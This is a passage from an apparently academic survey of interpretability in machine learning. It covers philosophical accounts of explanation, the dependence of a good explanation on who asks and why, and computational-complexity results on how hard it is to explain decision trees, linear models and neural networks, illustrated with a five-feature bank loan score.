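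The reply about deduction works only if any degree of unification is enough, but then the unificationist account would exclude very little. If an explanation has to belong to the set of arguments that unifies best, Prasetya is right. The reply about theories seems to address a different question. Shared designs and training methods may help explain why networks can learn to classify images, but deriving one patient's result still requires the weights of that particular network.

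Even if Prasetya is right, the argument gives little support to ranking models by size. The bank's five-feature score has few premises, but its range is also narrow because it covers only loan applications. Prasetya also notes that some kinds of complexity are irrelevant to unification. Schrödinger's equation takes more advanced mathematics to follow than Newton's law of gravity, but that does not make it less explanatory.

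### Valid explanations and good ones

Even if every network has an explanation, as Erasmus and colleagues argue, researchers still need to know which explanations are worth having. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) address this question for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the internal mechanisms of neural networks. They count an explanation in this field as valid if it concerns the network itself, refers to real things inside it, gives a step-by-step causal account and makes testable predictions.

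Every network has at least one explanation that meets these conditions, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the "straightforward explanation". It is the complete record of the network's computation on a given input, including both the weights and what they did to that input. It amounts to a formal proof that this input gives this output. It is perfectly accurate, but they do not think it is a good explanation.

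To say why, they draw on several traditions in the philosophy of science for a list of "explanatory virtues". Three matter most. A good explanation is simple. It is fruitful, meaning that it predicts cases its author had not seen. And it is hard to vary, which they define as being at a local maximum of

log(accuracy of *E*) − (complexity of *E*),

so that no small change to the explanation *E* improves the balance between fit and complexity.

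The record of the 1,000-unit network on −3 does badly on all three. It contains a thousand intermediate results and doesn't help predict the output for −4. Deleting one copy of unit B changes the result only from 3 to 2.994. This description of the same network does much better: "The network adds the positive part of the input to the negative part with its sign reversed, and the computation is divided among many identical copies."

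So the size of a model does not determine the size of its best explanation. An explanation can also be simple by one measure and complex by another. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish the number of entities an explanation mentions, the number of bits needed to write it down, and the length of the shortest program that would generate it. A full description of the 1,000-unit network mentions a thousand units, but a program of a few lines could generate that description.

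Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend the virtues as signs that an explanation is true. But the straightforward explanation is certainly true, so its faults lie in what people can do with it. In particular, it does little to help them follow or predict the network. This fits the distinction Erasmus and colleagues draw between explanation and understanding.

A short explanation also has to match the way the network works. The very simple formula √(*x*²) gives the same outputs as the absolute-value network, but the network never squares anything. In their companion paper, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation "behaviourally faithful" if it reproduces the network's outputs. It is "explanatorily faithful" to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the network's activations at each layer. This distinction captures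 Rudin's complaint about explanations that predict a score correctly from features the model never used.

### Why simple models are easy to grasp

The complexity view might still be right that some models are easy to understand because they are simple. Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, tests this by asking what makes the standard examples interpretable. He considers only how well people can grasp the whole function a trained model computes, not whether that function represents the world accurately. People show that they grasp a function by, for example, working out how changing the input would change the output, or anticipating its general behaviour without calculating.

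Linear models are easy to grasp because each feature makes its own contribution and the contributions add up. What people learn about a linear model from some inputs also holds for all others, and Räz notes that only linear models have this property. For example, if a bank scores applicants with a linear model, each late payment might lower the score by five points, whatever the applicant's income or age.

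Trees have almost none of these features. A tree's output stays constant within a region and then jumps, and the output in one region doesn't help predict the output in the next. One more late payment may turn an approval into a refusal for one applicant and make no difference to another. People understand a tree from the top down, by seeing how its questions divide the applicants and then reading the answer for each group. This works only for small trees, because a tree with no size limit can fit any dataset, however complicated.

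Räz looks for a mathematical property that explains why linear models and small decision trees are both interpretable, and does not find one. A small tree need not be linear, smooth, continuous or even monotone (always rising or always falling as a feature increases). The only functions that belong to both families are constants, such as a model that gives every applicant the same score. He concludes that the two model types represent different paradigms of interpretability.

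Additive models extend the linear paradigm. They have the form

*f*(*x*) = *α* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + … + *f*ₙ(*x*ₙ),

where each *fᵢ* can be a curve. Someone can plot the curve for debt and read it separately from the curve for income, because the effect of more debt does not depend on income. Another method, MARS (multivariate adaptive regression splines), builds a function from pieces that are flat up to some point and then straight, or the reverse. The absolute-value network has this form, with both pieces meeting at zero. MARS can also multiply pieces together, so that debt can matter more when income is low. Additive models thus allow complicated curves but no interactions, and MARS allows interactions but only simple pieces. Räz sees no single scale that would settle which is simpler.

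MARS limits a model's complexity with a penalty that adds one term for the number of variables, as in a linear model, and another for the number of splits, as in a tree. Räz points out that no theory fixes the weight of each term, and that users choose it pragmatically.

Räz concludes that four things tend to make a model harder to grasp: more input features, more parts, more complicated curves for single features, and more complicated interactions between features. These do not combine into one score. Even a small decision tree, for example, can contain interactions between many features, yet it is easy to read because the interactions take the form of a sequence of yes-or-no questions. Some comparisons are still possible without a single scale, since deep networks do badly on all four. Räz does not think the lack of a single scale makes interpretability ill-defined either, because one can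 state clearly what people grasp about each type of model and how they grasp it.

### A claim about explanation or about people?

The complexity view is hard to defend as a claim about explanation. On four of the five accounts above, extra parts leave an explanation intact, and on the unificationist account the number of premises is only one consideration. The view is much more plausible as a claim about human understanding. But understanding varies between people, which somewhat weakens the idea that a model is equally interpretable for everyone who uses it. Defenders of that idea can reply that everyone's memory and patience are limited in similar ways, so a smaller model will usually be easier for everyone to understand. That prediction has to be tested empirically.

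People know in advance that a small model, such as a five-feature score, has a short, true explanation, because the complete record of its calculation is already short. The example of the 1,000 copied units can obscure this advantage. With a large network, someone has to find a short, true explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that people can understand the algorithms learned by networks that generalise well to new data. They call this the "Principle of Explanatory Optimism" and argue that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed unless it is true.

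A network can be hard to understand for reasons other than its size. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that brains and large collections of molecules are complex too, and attributes the main difficulty to the features that deep networks learn, which are not readily interpretable. Even a tiny linear model would not be decomposable in Lipton's sense if it took such features as inputs.

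## Philosophy of explanation: does a good explanation depend on who asks and why?

In *The Scientific Image* (1980), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and that the context in which someone asks determines what counts as an answer. In his account, a why-question has three parts. The topic is the fact to be explained. The contrast class is the set of alternatives the asker has in mind, including the topic itself. The relevance relation fixes what kind of consideration the asker is looking for. An answer has the form

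*P*, rather than the other members of *X*, because *A*,

where *P* is the topic, *X* is the contrast class and *A* is a true statement that is relevant in the required way. For example, someone who asks why Adam ate the apple may want to know why Adam ate it and not Eve, or why he ate an apple and not a pear. Someone who asks why blood circulates may want a cause (the heart pumps it) or a function (it carries oxygen to the tissues).

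The bank's five-feature score can illustrate all of this. The bank refused an applicant who had 3 points and needed 10. Three people might ask why:

| Who asks | Why this refusal, and not… | What counts as relevant | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | an approval? | Things the applicant could change | Three recent late payments. With one, the total would have been 13. |
| Loan officer | the refusal of another applicant, who has the same record but earns 70,000? | Differences between the two files | Income. The other applicant got 9 more points for it, for a total of 12. |
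| Auditor | an approval? | Evidence for counting late payments at all | Past borrowers with late payments defaulted more often. |

Citing late payments doesn't answer the loan officer's question, because both applicants have three. The applicant's and auditor's questions have the same topic and contrast class but need different answers. The applicant and the loan officer can calculate their answers from the model's weights, so a small model helps them both. The auditor's answer is not in the model, whatever its size. Smart and Kasirzadeh (2024) argue in *Beyond Model Interpretability* that interpreting outputs in some morally important domains may require explanations that cite social structures, for example to show why one group of applicants has shorter job histories than another.

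The table gives the applicant both a fact and a hypothetical. Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, points out that researchers often call both "contrastive explanations". An applicant contesting the refusal needs the fact about the three late payments, while one planning to reapply needs the hypothetical about having only one late payment. Räz (2024) notes in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* that contrasts can also concern models or data. For example, an applicant might ask why this year's model refused them when last year's would have approved them.

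### What different people need to know

Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, takes a similar approach to opacity. He starts from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition, which says that a system is opaque to a person who does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Zednik takes these to be the steps or states that the person could cite to explain the output. By this definition, a system is opaque only relative to a person. Everyday usage is less consistent. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, observes that "transparency" may refer either to a property of AI systems or to the situation of the people trying to know about them.

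Zednik's example is also a loan system. The teller who enters the data has to know the format for dates of birth. The employee who makes the decision has to know that an output of 0.794 means a fairly high risk. The applicant wants to know which factors counted. A regulator needs to find out whether the system has learned to link a foreign place of birth with high risk. An engineer who has to correct such a link is the only one of the five who needs to know the variables inside the system.

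The others mostly need to know what the system does or why it does it. By "why", Zednik means which features of the world make the outputs appropriate. He retells a story, probably apocryphal, about a network that was trained to tell friendly tanks from enemy tanks. The photographers had taken all the friendly tanks in sunshine and all the enemy tanks under cloud. The network had learned to recognise the weather, but people who knew only what it did would have trusted it.

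Zednik assigns questions to people by their role, which hides some disagreements. He thinks it makes sense for the law to give applicants answers about why but not about how, because their data belong to them and the processing belongs to the company. But that is a claim about what applicants are entitled to, and an applicant who suspects an error in the calculation might well need to know how the system works.

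Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, try to bring such disagreements into the open. They define a model as explainable to an audience to the extent that someone can give the audience information that lets it draw the inferences it needs for the purposes at issue. The people discussing the model set these purposes, and the audience may not be among them. Two people may therefore agree on all the facts about the bank's network but disagree about whether it is explainable, because they disagree about whether applicants should be able to contest a decision or just improve their chances next time.

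Nyrup and Robinson list complexity as one of five obstacles to explainability, along with secrecy, an audience that lacks the technical vocabulary, inputs that the audience cannot connect to anything it knows, and gaps in knowledge of the subject itself. They illustrate the last two with a system that predicts congestion at a road junction from camera images. Its one simple linear rule is that more activity in a certain group of pixels makes congestion more likely.

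- If the pixels are scattered across several cameras, the rule means nothing to a traffic engineer.
- If they show the turn-off to a main road that leads to the junction, the engineer can see why the rule works and judge whether it will still work during roadworks.
- If they show a car park in another part of the city, the engineer knows what the rule refers to but not why it works.

The rule is equally simple in all three cases, so a defender of the complexity view can call it equally interpretable. But they would then have to admit that an interpretable rule can leave the engineer unable to judge when to rely on it.

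Nyrup and Robinson note that simplifying the model or improving the audience's ability to reason about it may be better than giving people more information. According to Aarhus University's *New article by Rune Nyrup*, a 2026 revision of their framework also draws on research on AI literacy.

### Three kinds of transparency

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel (2020) distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about a program. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened in a particular run, including the hardware and data used.

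Creel argues that people can have any one of these without the others. An engineer can trace every unit of a small neural network and still not see what rule it uses to classify images. Cosmic rays can corrupt the data from telescopes carried by balloons, and no one could discover this by reading the program. Similarly, if the bank has wrongly recorded a late payment, someone who knows all five weights in its score won't find the error without checking the file.

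The kind of transparency people should seek depends on what they are trying to do. Creel discusses LIME, a tool that fits a simple linear model around a single prediction. LIME might show a doctor that a system's diagnosis of flu depended on sneezing, a headache and the absence of fatigue. Creel counts this as a type of functional transparency, even though the diagnostic system never builds such a linear model. A step-by-step record of the system's calculation would be useless to the doctor but would help engineers find certain faults.

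### Understanding without a strictly true explanation

Páez proposes that researchers aim for understanding rather than explanation. Philosophers of science have traditionally required explanations to be true, and he thinks no one can meet this requirement for black boxes, because even all of a network's weights do not show why it made a particular decision. Understanding is less strict about truth. A subway map distorts the distances between stations to make the system easier to understand, but it must still show the right lines, stations and intersections. Similarly, a small tree that approximates a neural network may be "true enough", a phrase Páez takes from the philosopher Catherine Elgin, if its errors don't matter for the purpose. Users also need to know where the approximation fails.

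Páez probably overstates the obstacle. If Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher are right, the full record of a network's calculation is a true explanation, although most people could do nothing with it. But he also argues, without relying on that obstacle, that doctors and parole officers who use a model are not supposed to become computer scientists, so what helps them will differ from what helps the developer.

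His standard for understanding is also demanding. Someone who has heard on television that greenhouse gases cause global warming knows why the Earth is warming. But according to Páez, they do not understand why unless they can answer questions such as what would happen if all human activity stopped. By that standard, an applicant who knows only that late payments led to the refusal does not understand the decision. They would also have to know how other changes would have affected it, which Páez thinks requires some grasp of the model as a whole. If he is right, explanations of single decisions are not enough for understanding, which is a problem for some versions of the explanation view. But many applicants may not need this kind of understanding, and may only want to know what to do before they apply again.

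### Interpretability as a means to other goals

Krishnan (2020) goes further in *Against Interpretability*, arguing that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as fairness or reliability, and that it is only one of the possible means. Krishnan thinks that treating opacity as the problem makes people overlook other solutions. For example, the bank's auditor could compare refusal and default rates across groups of applicants without knowing how the network works internally.

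Krishnan also doubts that a description of a model's internal workings would give people what they want. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary of *Against Interpretability*, quotes her comparison with a person who, when asked to defend an answer, describes "how their neurons are firing". This description gives a cause of the answer but does not justify it. Pedeferri notes that Krishnan does not claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning the concept of interpretability.

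Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue in *Justifiability and AI* that people can trust a model that no one can explain, as long as it is reliable and there is an acceptable ethical justification for how its use distributes benefits and harms. People have trusted paracetamol for decades, although scientists do not fully understand how it relieves pain. Understanding a model is also not enough to make it trustworthy. Babic and colleagues imagine a simple, transparent algorithm for allocating donor organs that is fair except that it reduces a patient's chances by a tenth if they drive a red sports car. People who understood this algorithm would trust it less.

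The sports car example also shows why transparency is useful, since anyone who read the algorithm would find the flaw. If a network had learned the same rule, an auditor would probably find it only if they thought to test for cars. Krishnan's argument therefore seems strongest for goals that people can state in advance and measure, such as equal error rates across groups, and weaker when no one yet knows what might be wrong.

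### When opacity matters in medicine

Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, also starts from purposes but ends up more favourable to interpretable models. Clinicians already use drugs and scanners whose workings they cannot explain, so he thinks opacity is a problem only so far as it hinders some purpose. The two purposes he considers most important in clinical medicine are making sure that a model generalises to new patients and hospitals, and helping clinicians make good decisions with it.

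Opacity can make it hard to tell whether a model will work in another hospital. In one study of Covid-19 detection, many of the networks relied on features such as text markers on the X-ray or the position of the patient's shoulders, which may not predict the disease elsewhere. Clinicians who do not know what a prediction is based on also cannot easily tell when to override it. The philosopher Alex John London has argued that clinical trials can deal with such worries, as they do for drugs. Grote replies that people learn less about other hospitals from a trial of a model than from a trial of a drug, because a new camera or poor lighting can make a model fail. He accepts that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to generalise, but it can help people detect shortcuts like those in the Covid-19 study.

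Grote thinks simple models such as regression models and decision trees are unlikely to be an equal substitute for a deep network that performs extremely well on a clinical task. He has more hope for "moderate" interpretability by design, in which developers build readable components into a deep network. His main example is a model Rudin helped to develop, which compares regions of a mammogram with learned examples of tumour edges. The model scored about 0.84 and radiologists scored 0.91 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

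Grote concedes that it is unclear how this model compares with an unconstrained network and whether the model reduces diagnostic errors. He also finds the boundary between built-in and post-hoc explanations blurry, and asks whether it matters if developers build a map of the important regions into a network's last layers or place it on top. He still prefers a model with stable performance and reasonably well-known workings to one that does brilliantly under some conditions but can fail badly under others, and he presents this preference as a value judgement.

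### False explanations that satisfy the audience

If a good explanation is one that serves its audience, a false but pleasing one might qualify. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon made a related objection to van Fraassen in 1987. Because van Fraassen put no limits on the relevance relation, an astrologer could ask why someone died on a certain day, treat the positions of the planets as relevant, and get an "explanation" that cites them. That answer would meet van Fraassen's requirement that it cite a truth, since the planets really were in those positions.

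*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) distinguishes a correct answer to a question from a good answer for a particular audience. It favours the second standard for AI, on the grounds that explanations are pointless if users cannot understand them. But it calls for a "reasonably non-subjective" version of that standard.

Nyrup and Robinson largely accept the consequence. A comatose patient's relatives might believe in astrology and ask why an AI system expects no recovery. If the only purpose is to help them tell a coherent story about the illness, information about the stars is a good explanation by the definition above. Nyrup and Robinson reply that this is rarely the only purpose, and that the same information would be a bad explanation wherever accuracy matters. They add that giving relatives only a coherent story is arguably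 paternalistic and manipulative. They think this ethical criticism is stronger than denying that astrology can ever explain anything.

Another reply is that the question depends on the audience but the truth of the answer does not. The applicant chooses what to ask, and the weights and the file then determine which answers are right. If the bank says it had too many good applicants that month, the explanation may be comforting, but it is false, because the bank approves everyone with 10 points. To exclude astrology, the reply must require both that the cited fact is true and that the decision was made because of it. Saturn may have been rising when the applicant was born, but this made no difference to their score.

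This reply answers the charge that anything can count as an explanation, as long as truth is part of the standard. Nyrup and Robinson require an explanation to be true only when its purpose requires it. This usually makes little difference, since an applicant who acts on a false explanation will probably fail again. But it matters when the purpose is to reassure people, since a false explanation can also reassure them. A company may care more about that purpose than its customers do.

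Even if explanations are required to be true, approximate ones are not strictly true, so someone has to decide how much error is acceptable for a given purpose. An approximation that is good enough for a developer who wants the general pattern may still be wrong about a particular applicant.

A question can also have several true answers. The bank could truthfully tell the applicant that earning 30,000 more would have brought their total to 12. If the late payments were the bank's own mistake, this answer would conceal it. With a five-feature score, the applicant can work out the other answers without relying on the bank to choose one.

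### When the purpose changes

People often reuse models, and a model that is interpretable enough for its first purpose may not be for the next. Nyrup and Robinson discuss a model that predicts whether patients with brain injuries will regain consciousness. It is a linear function of nine features from brain scans and clinical records, and it was 88% accurate on external data. Its developers called it interpretable. Nyrup and Robinson agree that it is interpretable for researchers, who can easily compare the features with earlier findings about the brain.

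A physician deciding whether to use the model in a hospital with different patients needs to know whether its predictions would be reliable there. One of the most important predictors is activity in a brain network that also varies with depression, antidepressants and childhood poverty, and no one knows whether such differences between patients would make the predictions unreliable. If a patient's blood test suggests recovery and the model does not, the doctor treating that patient needs to know how far the two depend on the same biological process.

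The model has nine features in all three uses, so a defender of the complexity view can say that it is interpretable in each, and that the missing information is about the brain. That seems a fair description, and Nyrup and Robinson do not insist that this information would be an explanation of the model. But if "interpretable" is used this way, a hospital cannot assume that its doctors will know when to rely on an interpretable model's predictions.

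The task view has its own difficulty when a model is reused for a different task. Suppose the bank finds that its explanations help refused applicants qualify later, and then sells the model to landlords for choosing tenants. The bank's tests would not show whether a landlord can spot a bad prediction or whether a rejected tenant can contest one. Someone would have to run new tests, which cost money and are easy to skip. If the model is the five-feature score, landlords and tenants can at least read the weights and ask whether, for example, the age of a person's oldest account should affect their chance of renting a flat.

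## Formal results: how hard it is to compute answers about a model

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) looked for a provable version of the usual ranking, which places linear models and trees above neural networks. They propose that one class of models is more interpretable than another if answering questions about its models' outputs takes less computation. This is close to the explanation view, because it judges models by how easily users could obtain explanations. It is also relevant to the other two views, which disagree about whether the ranking should change with the question.

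### Three questions about an output

The framework covers models whose inputs and output are all 1 (yes) or 0 (no). It concentrates on three questions:

- What is the smallest number of inputs that someone would have to flip to change the output? A refused applicant might ask this before applying again.
- What is the smallest set of inputs whose values settle the output, whatever the other inputs are? This set is a "minimum sufficient reason" for the decision.
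- If someone fixes only some of the inputs, how many ways of filling in the others give the output 1? This shows how likely approval is for, say, applicants with a recent late payment, if all the other combinations are equally likely.

Suppose a model outputs 1 when at least two of its three inputs are 1. For the input (1,1,1), flipping one input leaves the output unchanged, but flipping two changes it, so the minimum number of flips needed to change the output is 2. The smallest set of inputs that guarantees the output also has size 2, because two 1s settle the output, but if only one input is known, the other two could both be 0. With only the first input fixed at 1, 3 of the 4 possible completions give the output 1, all except (1,0,0).

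With three inputs, anyone can find these answers by listing all eight cases. With 60 free inputs there are about 10¹⁸ completions, and a computer checking a billion per second would need about 37 years. Finding the answers in a reasonable time then depends on whether the model's structure allows a shortcut.

### Degrees of difficulty

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, such as its square or cube. Computer scientists usually treat problems with such algorithms as manageable. They sort harder problems into classes, four of which matter here:

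- NP contains yes-or-no problems for which a "yes" is quick to check. "Can three flips change this network's output?" is one, because anyone can make the three flips and run the network.
- coNP contains problems for which a "no" is quick to check. "Do these features settle the output?" is one, because a single counterexample refutes it.
- Σ₂ᵖ contains problems such as "Is there a set of three features that settles the output?" With a network, even checking a proposed set can be hard.
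- #P contains counting problems, such as the one about completions.

A problem is "complete" for a class if it is among the hardest in that class. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem would give one for every problem in NP. Most experts believe no such algorithm exists, but this is still unproven, as Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) note in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*. The rankings below depend on that belief and similar ones.

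### The ranking of trees, linear models and networks

Barceló and colleagues compare three classes of model. Free binary decision diagrams generalise decision trees by allowing branches to rejoin. Perceptrons are linear models with a cut-off, like the bank's score. Multilayer perceptrons are ordinary neural networks. The table includes a fourth question, whether a given set of inputs is sufficient.

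| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest changes | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient set | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is this set sufficient? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Count completions | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The smallest sufficient set of inputs is easy to find for a linear model because each input supports the output by a fixed amount, its weight. A computer can rank the inputs by their support and add them, strongest first, until they settle the output. The inputs to a decision tree can't be ranked this way because each input's importance depends on the values of the others.

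Counting is easy with a tree because each leaf covers a known number of completions. Suppose a tree for the three-input vote tests the first input, then the second, and then the third if necessary. With the first input fixed at 1, the leaf for "second input is 1" covers two completions and the leaf for "second is 0, third is 1" covers one, for a total of three. For a linear model, counting completions is as hard as counting how many selections of objects stay under a weight limit.

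Every question except counting is harder to answer for networks than for the other two kinds of model. On counting, networks tie with linear models, partly because the complexity classes are broad. Counting becomes manageable for linear models if the weights are small whole numbers, as in the bank's score, and a computer can approximate the count efficiently for any weights. Under standard assumptions, neither is true of networks.

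These results support ranking models by form, but give little support for ranking them by number of parts. The proofs measure work relative to the model's size, so a tree with a million nodes belongs to the same "polynomial" class as a tree with ten. They also describe the worst case for a whole class, and a particular model can be much easier to analyze. For example, someone can test a network with three binary inputs completely by running it eight times. The results therefore don't answer Lipton's objection that a compact network may be easier to follow than an enormous tree.

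The comparison between trees and linear models supports the task view because its result depends on the question. A lender that wants to give each applicant the shortest sufficient reason should prefer a linear model on these grounds, while one that wants to know how often a given type of applicant succeeds should prefer a tree. Under the task view, though, interpretability also depends on the audience, which the proofs do not model.

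### What hardness means for someone who wants an explanation

An NP-complete problem may still have useful answers that are easy to find. A computer can start with all of an applicant's features and try removing each in turn, keeping a feature only if the remaining ones would not settle the decision without it. For a tree, each check takes polynomial time. The result is a sufficient reason from which no feature can be removed, although trying the features in a different order might have produced a shorter one.

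Artelt and colleagues observe that most existing methods for finding the fewest changes can find a change that works but cannot guarantee that it is the smallest. An applicant can rely on such advice if the bank has run the model on the changed file, but a smaller change might also be enough to qualify. Artelt and colleagues also prove that, in several settings, even finding a change within a fixed factor of the smallest is computationally hard.

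Requiring a set of features to determine a model's output only with high probability, rather than always, does not necessarily make the set easier to find. According to *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026), finding such sets is still hard for neural networks and for tree ensembles, which combine the predictions of many decision trees.

### Whether shallower networks are easier

The classes in the table don't distinguish shallow networks from deep ones, because the problems are already hard for networks with a few layers. Barceló and colleagues therefore used a finer theory, parameterized complexity, which assumes that some quantity is small. Here that quantity is the number of permitted changes, *k*. Some NP-complete problems can be solved in a time such as 2ᵏ × (size of the input), which for *k* = 10 is only about a thousand times the input's size. Theorists have defined a series of increasingly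 hard classes for problems that probably have no algorithm of this kind.

Barceló and colleagues bounded the level of the fewest-changes question on such a ladder for networks whose weights have few digits. The problem is no higher than level 10 for networks with 6 layers, and at least as hard as anything on level 11 for networks with 36. If the levels differ, which no one has proved, 6-layer networks are strictly more interpretable in this sense than 36-layer ones. The theorem does not establish such a difference between 6-layer and 12-layer networks.

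Explanations can also be hard to compute for shallow networks. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved that finding a small sufficient set of input features is hard even for networks with a single hidden layer (one layer of units between input and output).

### Explaining one decision and explaining the whole model

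Barceló and colleagues asked only about single outputs. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, added questions about a model's behaviour on all inputs. A global sufficient set contains enough features to settle the output for every possible case. The difficulty of finding the smallest set changes in opposite directions for different models:

| Model | For one decision | For all decisions |
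|---|---|---|
| Decision diagrams | NP-complete | polynomial |
| Perceptrons | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Multilayer networks | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |

The global question is easier for trees because it has only one minimal answer, so a computer can drop unneeded features in any order and always reach it. In the three-input vote, only the full set of three inputs settles the output for every case. For the single case (1,1,1), any two inputs are enough, so there are three minimal sets. In a larger model, the number of such sets can grow exponentially.

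The global question is harder for linear models because a weight does not show whether a feature ever changes a decision. Suppose an applicant needs 10 points, three yes-or-no features are worth 4, 6 and 8 points, and a fourth is worth 1. The fourth could change the decision only for an applicant with exactly 9 points from the others, but those totals are always even, so it never does, despite its non-zero weight. This is easy to see with four features, but with hundreds of features and irregular weights with many digits, it can require searching through an enormous number of combinations.

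An auditor who wants to know whether a feature such as age ever affects a decision can therefore get a guaranteed answer in polynomial time from even a very large tree, but not always from a linear model. One would expect the opposite, because people find a linear model easier to read than a very large tree. The result also means that counting a linear model's non-zero weights can overstate how many features matter.

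### Which kind of size matters

The difficulty of explaining a tree ensemble depends on whether it is large because it has many trees or because each tree is large. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, show that explaining an ensemble remains intractable even if every tree is tiny, as long as the number of trees can grow. But if the number of trees is small, several types of explanation can be computed efficiently, even when each tree is large. A developer who wants explanations that are easy to compute should therefore reduce the number of trees first.

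The same advice fails for linear models. Combining just two of them makes the explanations intractable to compute, although most of the questions are easy to answer for a single linear model. Counting models or parameters would not reveal this difference between trees and linear models.

### Finding circuits in neural networks

Researchers who study the inside of a network often look for a circuit, a subset of its parts that carries out a particular behaviour. Adolfi and colleagues studied how hard it is to find circuits. Their basic example is a sufficient circuit, a set of neurons that reproduces the network's output when the rest of the network is removed. Finding one below a given size is NP-complete if it has to work for a single input, and Σ₂ᵖ-complete if it has to work for all inputs. The global problem is therefore harder than the single-input one, the reverse of the result for sufficient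 sets of input features in networks.

Finding the smallest circuit stays hard when the network has few layers, and Adolfi and colleagues also rule out five kinds of approximation. But they found that a computer can, in polynomial time, identify a circuit that reproduces the network's output on a given input, along with one neuron whose removal would break the circuit. Such a "quasi-minimal" circuit may include many neurons that do nothing useful.

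Adolfi and colleagues use this result to explain the mixed record of automated circuit discovery. One well-known method removes components one at a time, keeping each removal only if the network's behaviour hardly changes. It runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to find minimal circuits in general, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal ones. Its circuits can therefore be useful yet contain superfluous parts or fail on inputs the researchers did not test. Trained networks might have structure that makes the search easier than the worst case, but Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against this.

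### A cost of simplicity

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, study what a decision-maker loses by using a simple model to rank applicants and accept a fixed share of them. They define a simple model as one that groups applicants with different records and gives them all the group's average score, as a shallow tree or a model that ignores some features does. They prove that whenever such a model groups people with different true qualifications, a more complex model exists that is both more accurate and more favourable to a disadvantaged group.

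Suppose a bank can make 100 loans. Its 100 high-income applicants repay 80% of the time, and 20 of them belong to a disadvantaged group. Its 100 low-income applicants repay 74% of the time on average, but they include 10 people from the disadvantaged group who have perfect rent records and repay 95% of the time. A simple rule that looks only at whether income is high accepts all the high-income applicants. A more complex rule accepts those 10 first and then 90 of the high-income applicants at random. The expected repayment rate rises from 80% to 81.5%, and the expected number of borrowers from the disadvantaged group from 20 to 28. The general proof works by finding people like these 10, or people from the advantaged group whose qualifications are below their group's average score.

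Simplification can also create a reason to discriminate. If a college stops reading essays, disadvantaged students with excellent essays lose a way to show their ability. If fewer students from poorly funded schools write strong essays, an applicant's background now helps predict the quality of the unread essay. A college that cares only about accuracy then gains an incentive to hold that background against applicants.

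The theorem assumes that group membership makes no difference to qualifications once all features are known, and that fewer people in the disadvantaged group have strong records. Agarwal's *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Interpretability in Machine Learning* proves a similar result without the second assumption, using a fairness measure that gives more weight to errors that hurt the disadvantaged group. But Agarwal notes that the framework does not cover linear classifiers, so it does not directly apply to the bank's five-feature score.

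The theorem also has limited practical force because the improvement it guarantees can be tiny. In Agarwal's proof, the more complex rule moves an arbitrarily small share of people up the ranking. This is compatible with Rudin's finding that small models often perform about as well as large ones. The rule also moves up only disadvantaged applicants and leaves behind advantaged applicants with identical records, which many people would consider unfair. Finally, the theorem assumes that the true averages are known. Kleinberg and Mullainathan acknowledge that simpler models often predict new cases better when data are limited.

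These results weaken one argument for simple models, that simplicity promotes fairness, but they don't imply that simple models are less interpretable. An auditor may still find unfairness more easily in a model that people can read.

### Whether there is one right explanation

Even with unlimited computing power, a question about a model may have several equally good answers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis at the time, which did not correct for the number of tests, linked parts of its brain to the emotions in the pictures. Interpretability methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

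The paper attributes much of this to a lack of identifiability. It defines an interpretability task by which questions the explanation should answer, what forms of explanation are allowed, and how to measure error. The task is identifiable if exactly one allowed explanation has the lowest expected error, apart from differences that the researchers have agreed to ignore. For example, if a network contains two mechanisms that each produce the same output on their own, two incompatible circuits may explain that output equally well.

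Identifiability therefore depends on the network, the behaviour under study and all three choices. In the three-input vote, the question "Which two inputs settle the output for (1,1,1)?" has three right answers, while "Which inputs settle the output in every case?" has one. Researchers can rule out some explanations by asking more discriminating questions, for instance by changing the network's internal activity, or by allowing fewer forms of explanation. If several explanations remain, the paper recommends reporting all of them rather than choosing one arbitrarily.

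This fits the task view's claim that no explanation is best for every purpose. But "task" here means a formal specification, and the paper explicitly excludes studies of what people understand. Once researchers have made the three choices, there is an objective answer to which explanations are best.

### Hard for a computer and hard for a person

Barceló and colleagues present their definition as a test of whether a formal notion agrees with common beliefs about models, without claiming that it is the right definition of interpretability. Its agreement with those beliefs about networks is therefore not independent evidence that people understand trees and linear models better.

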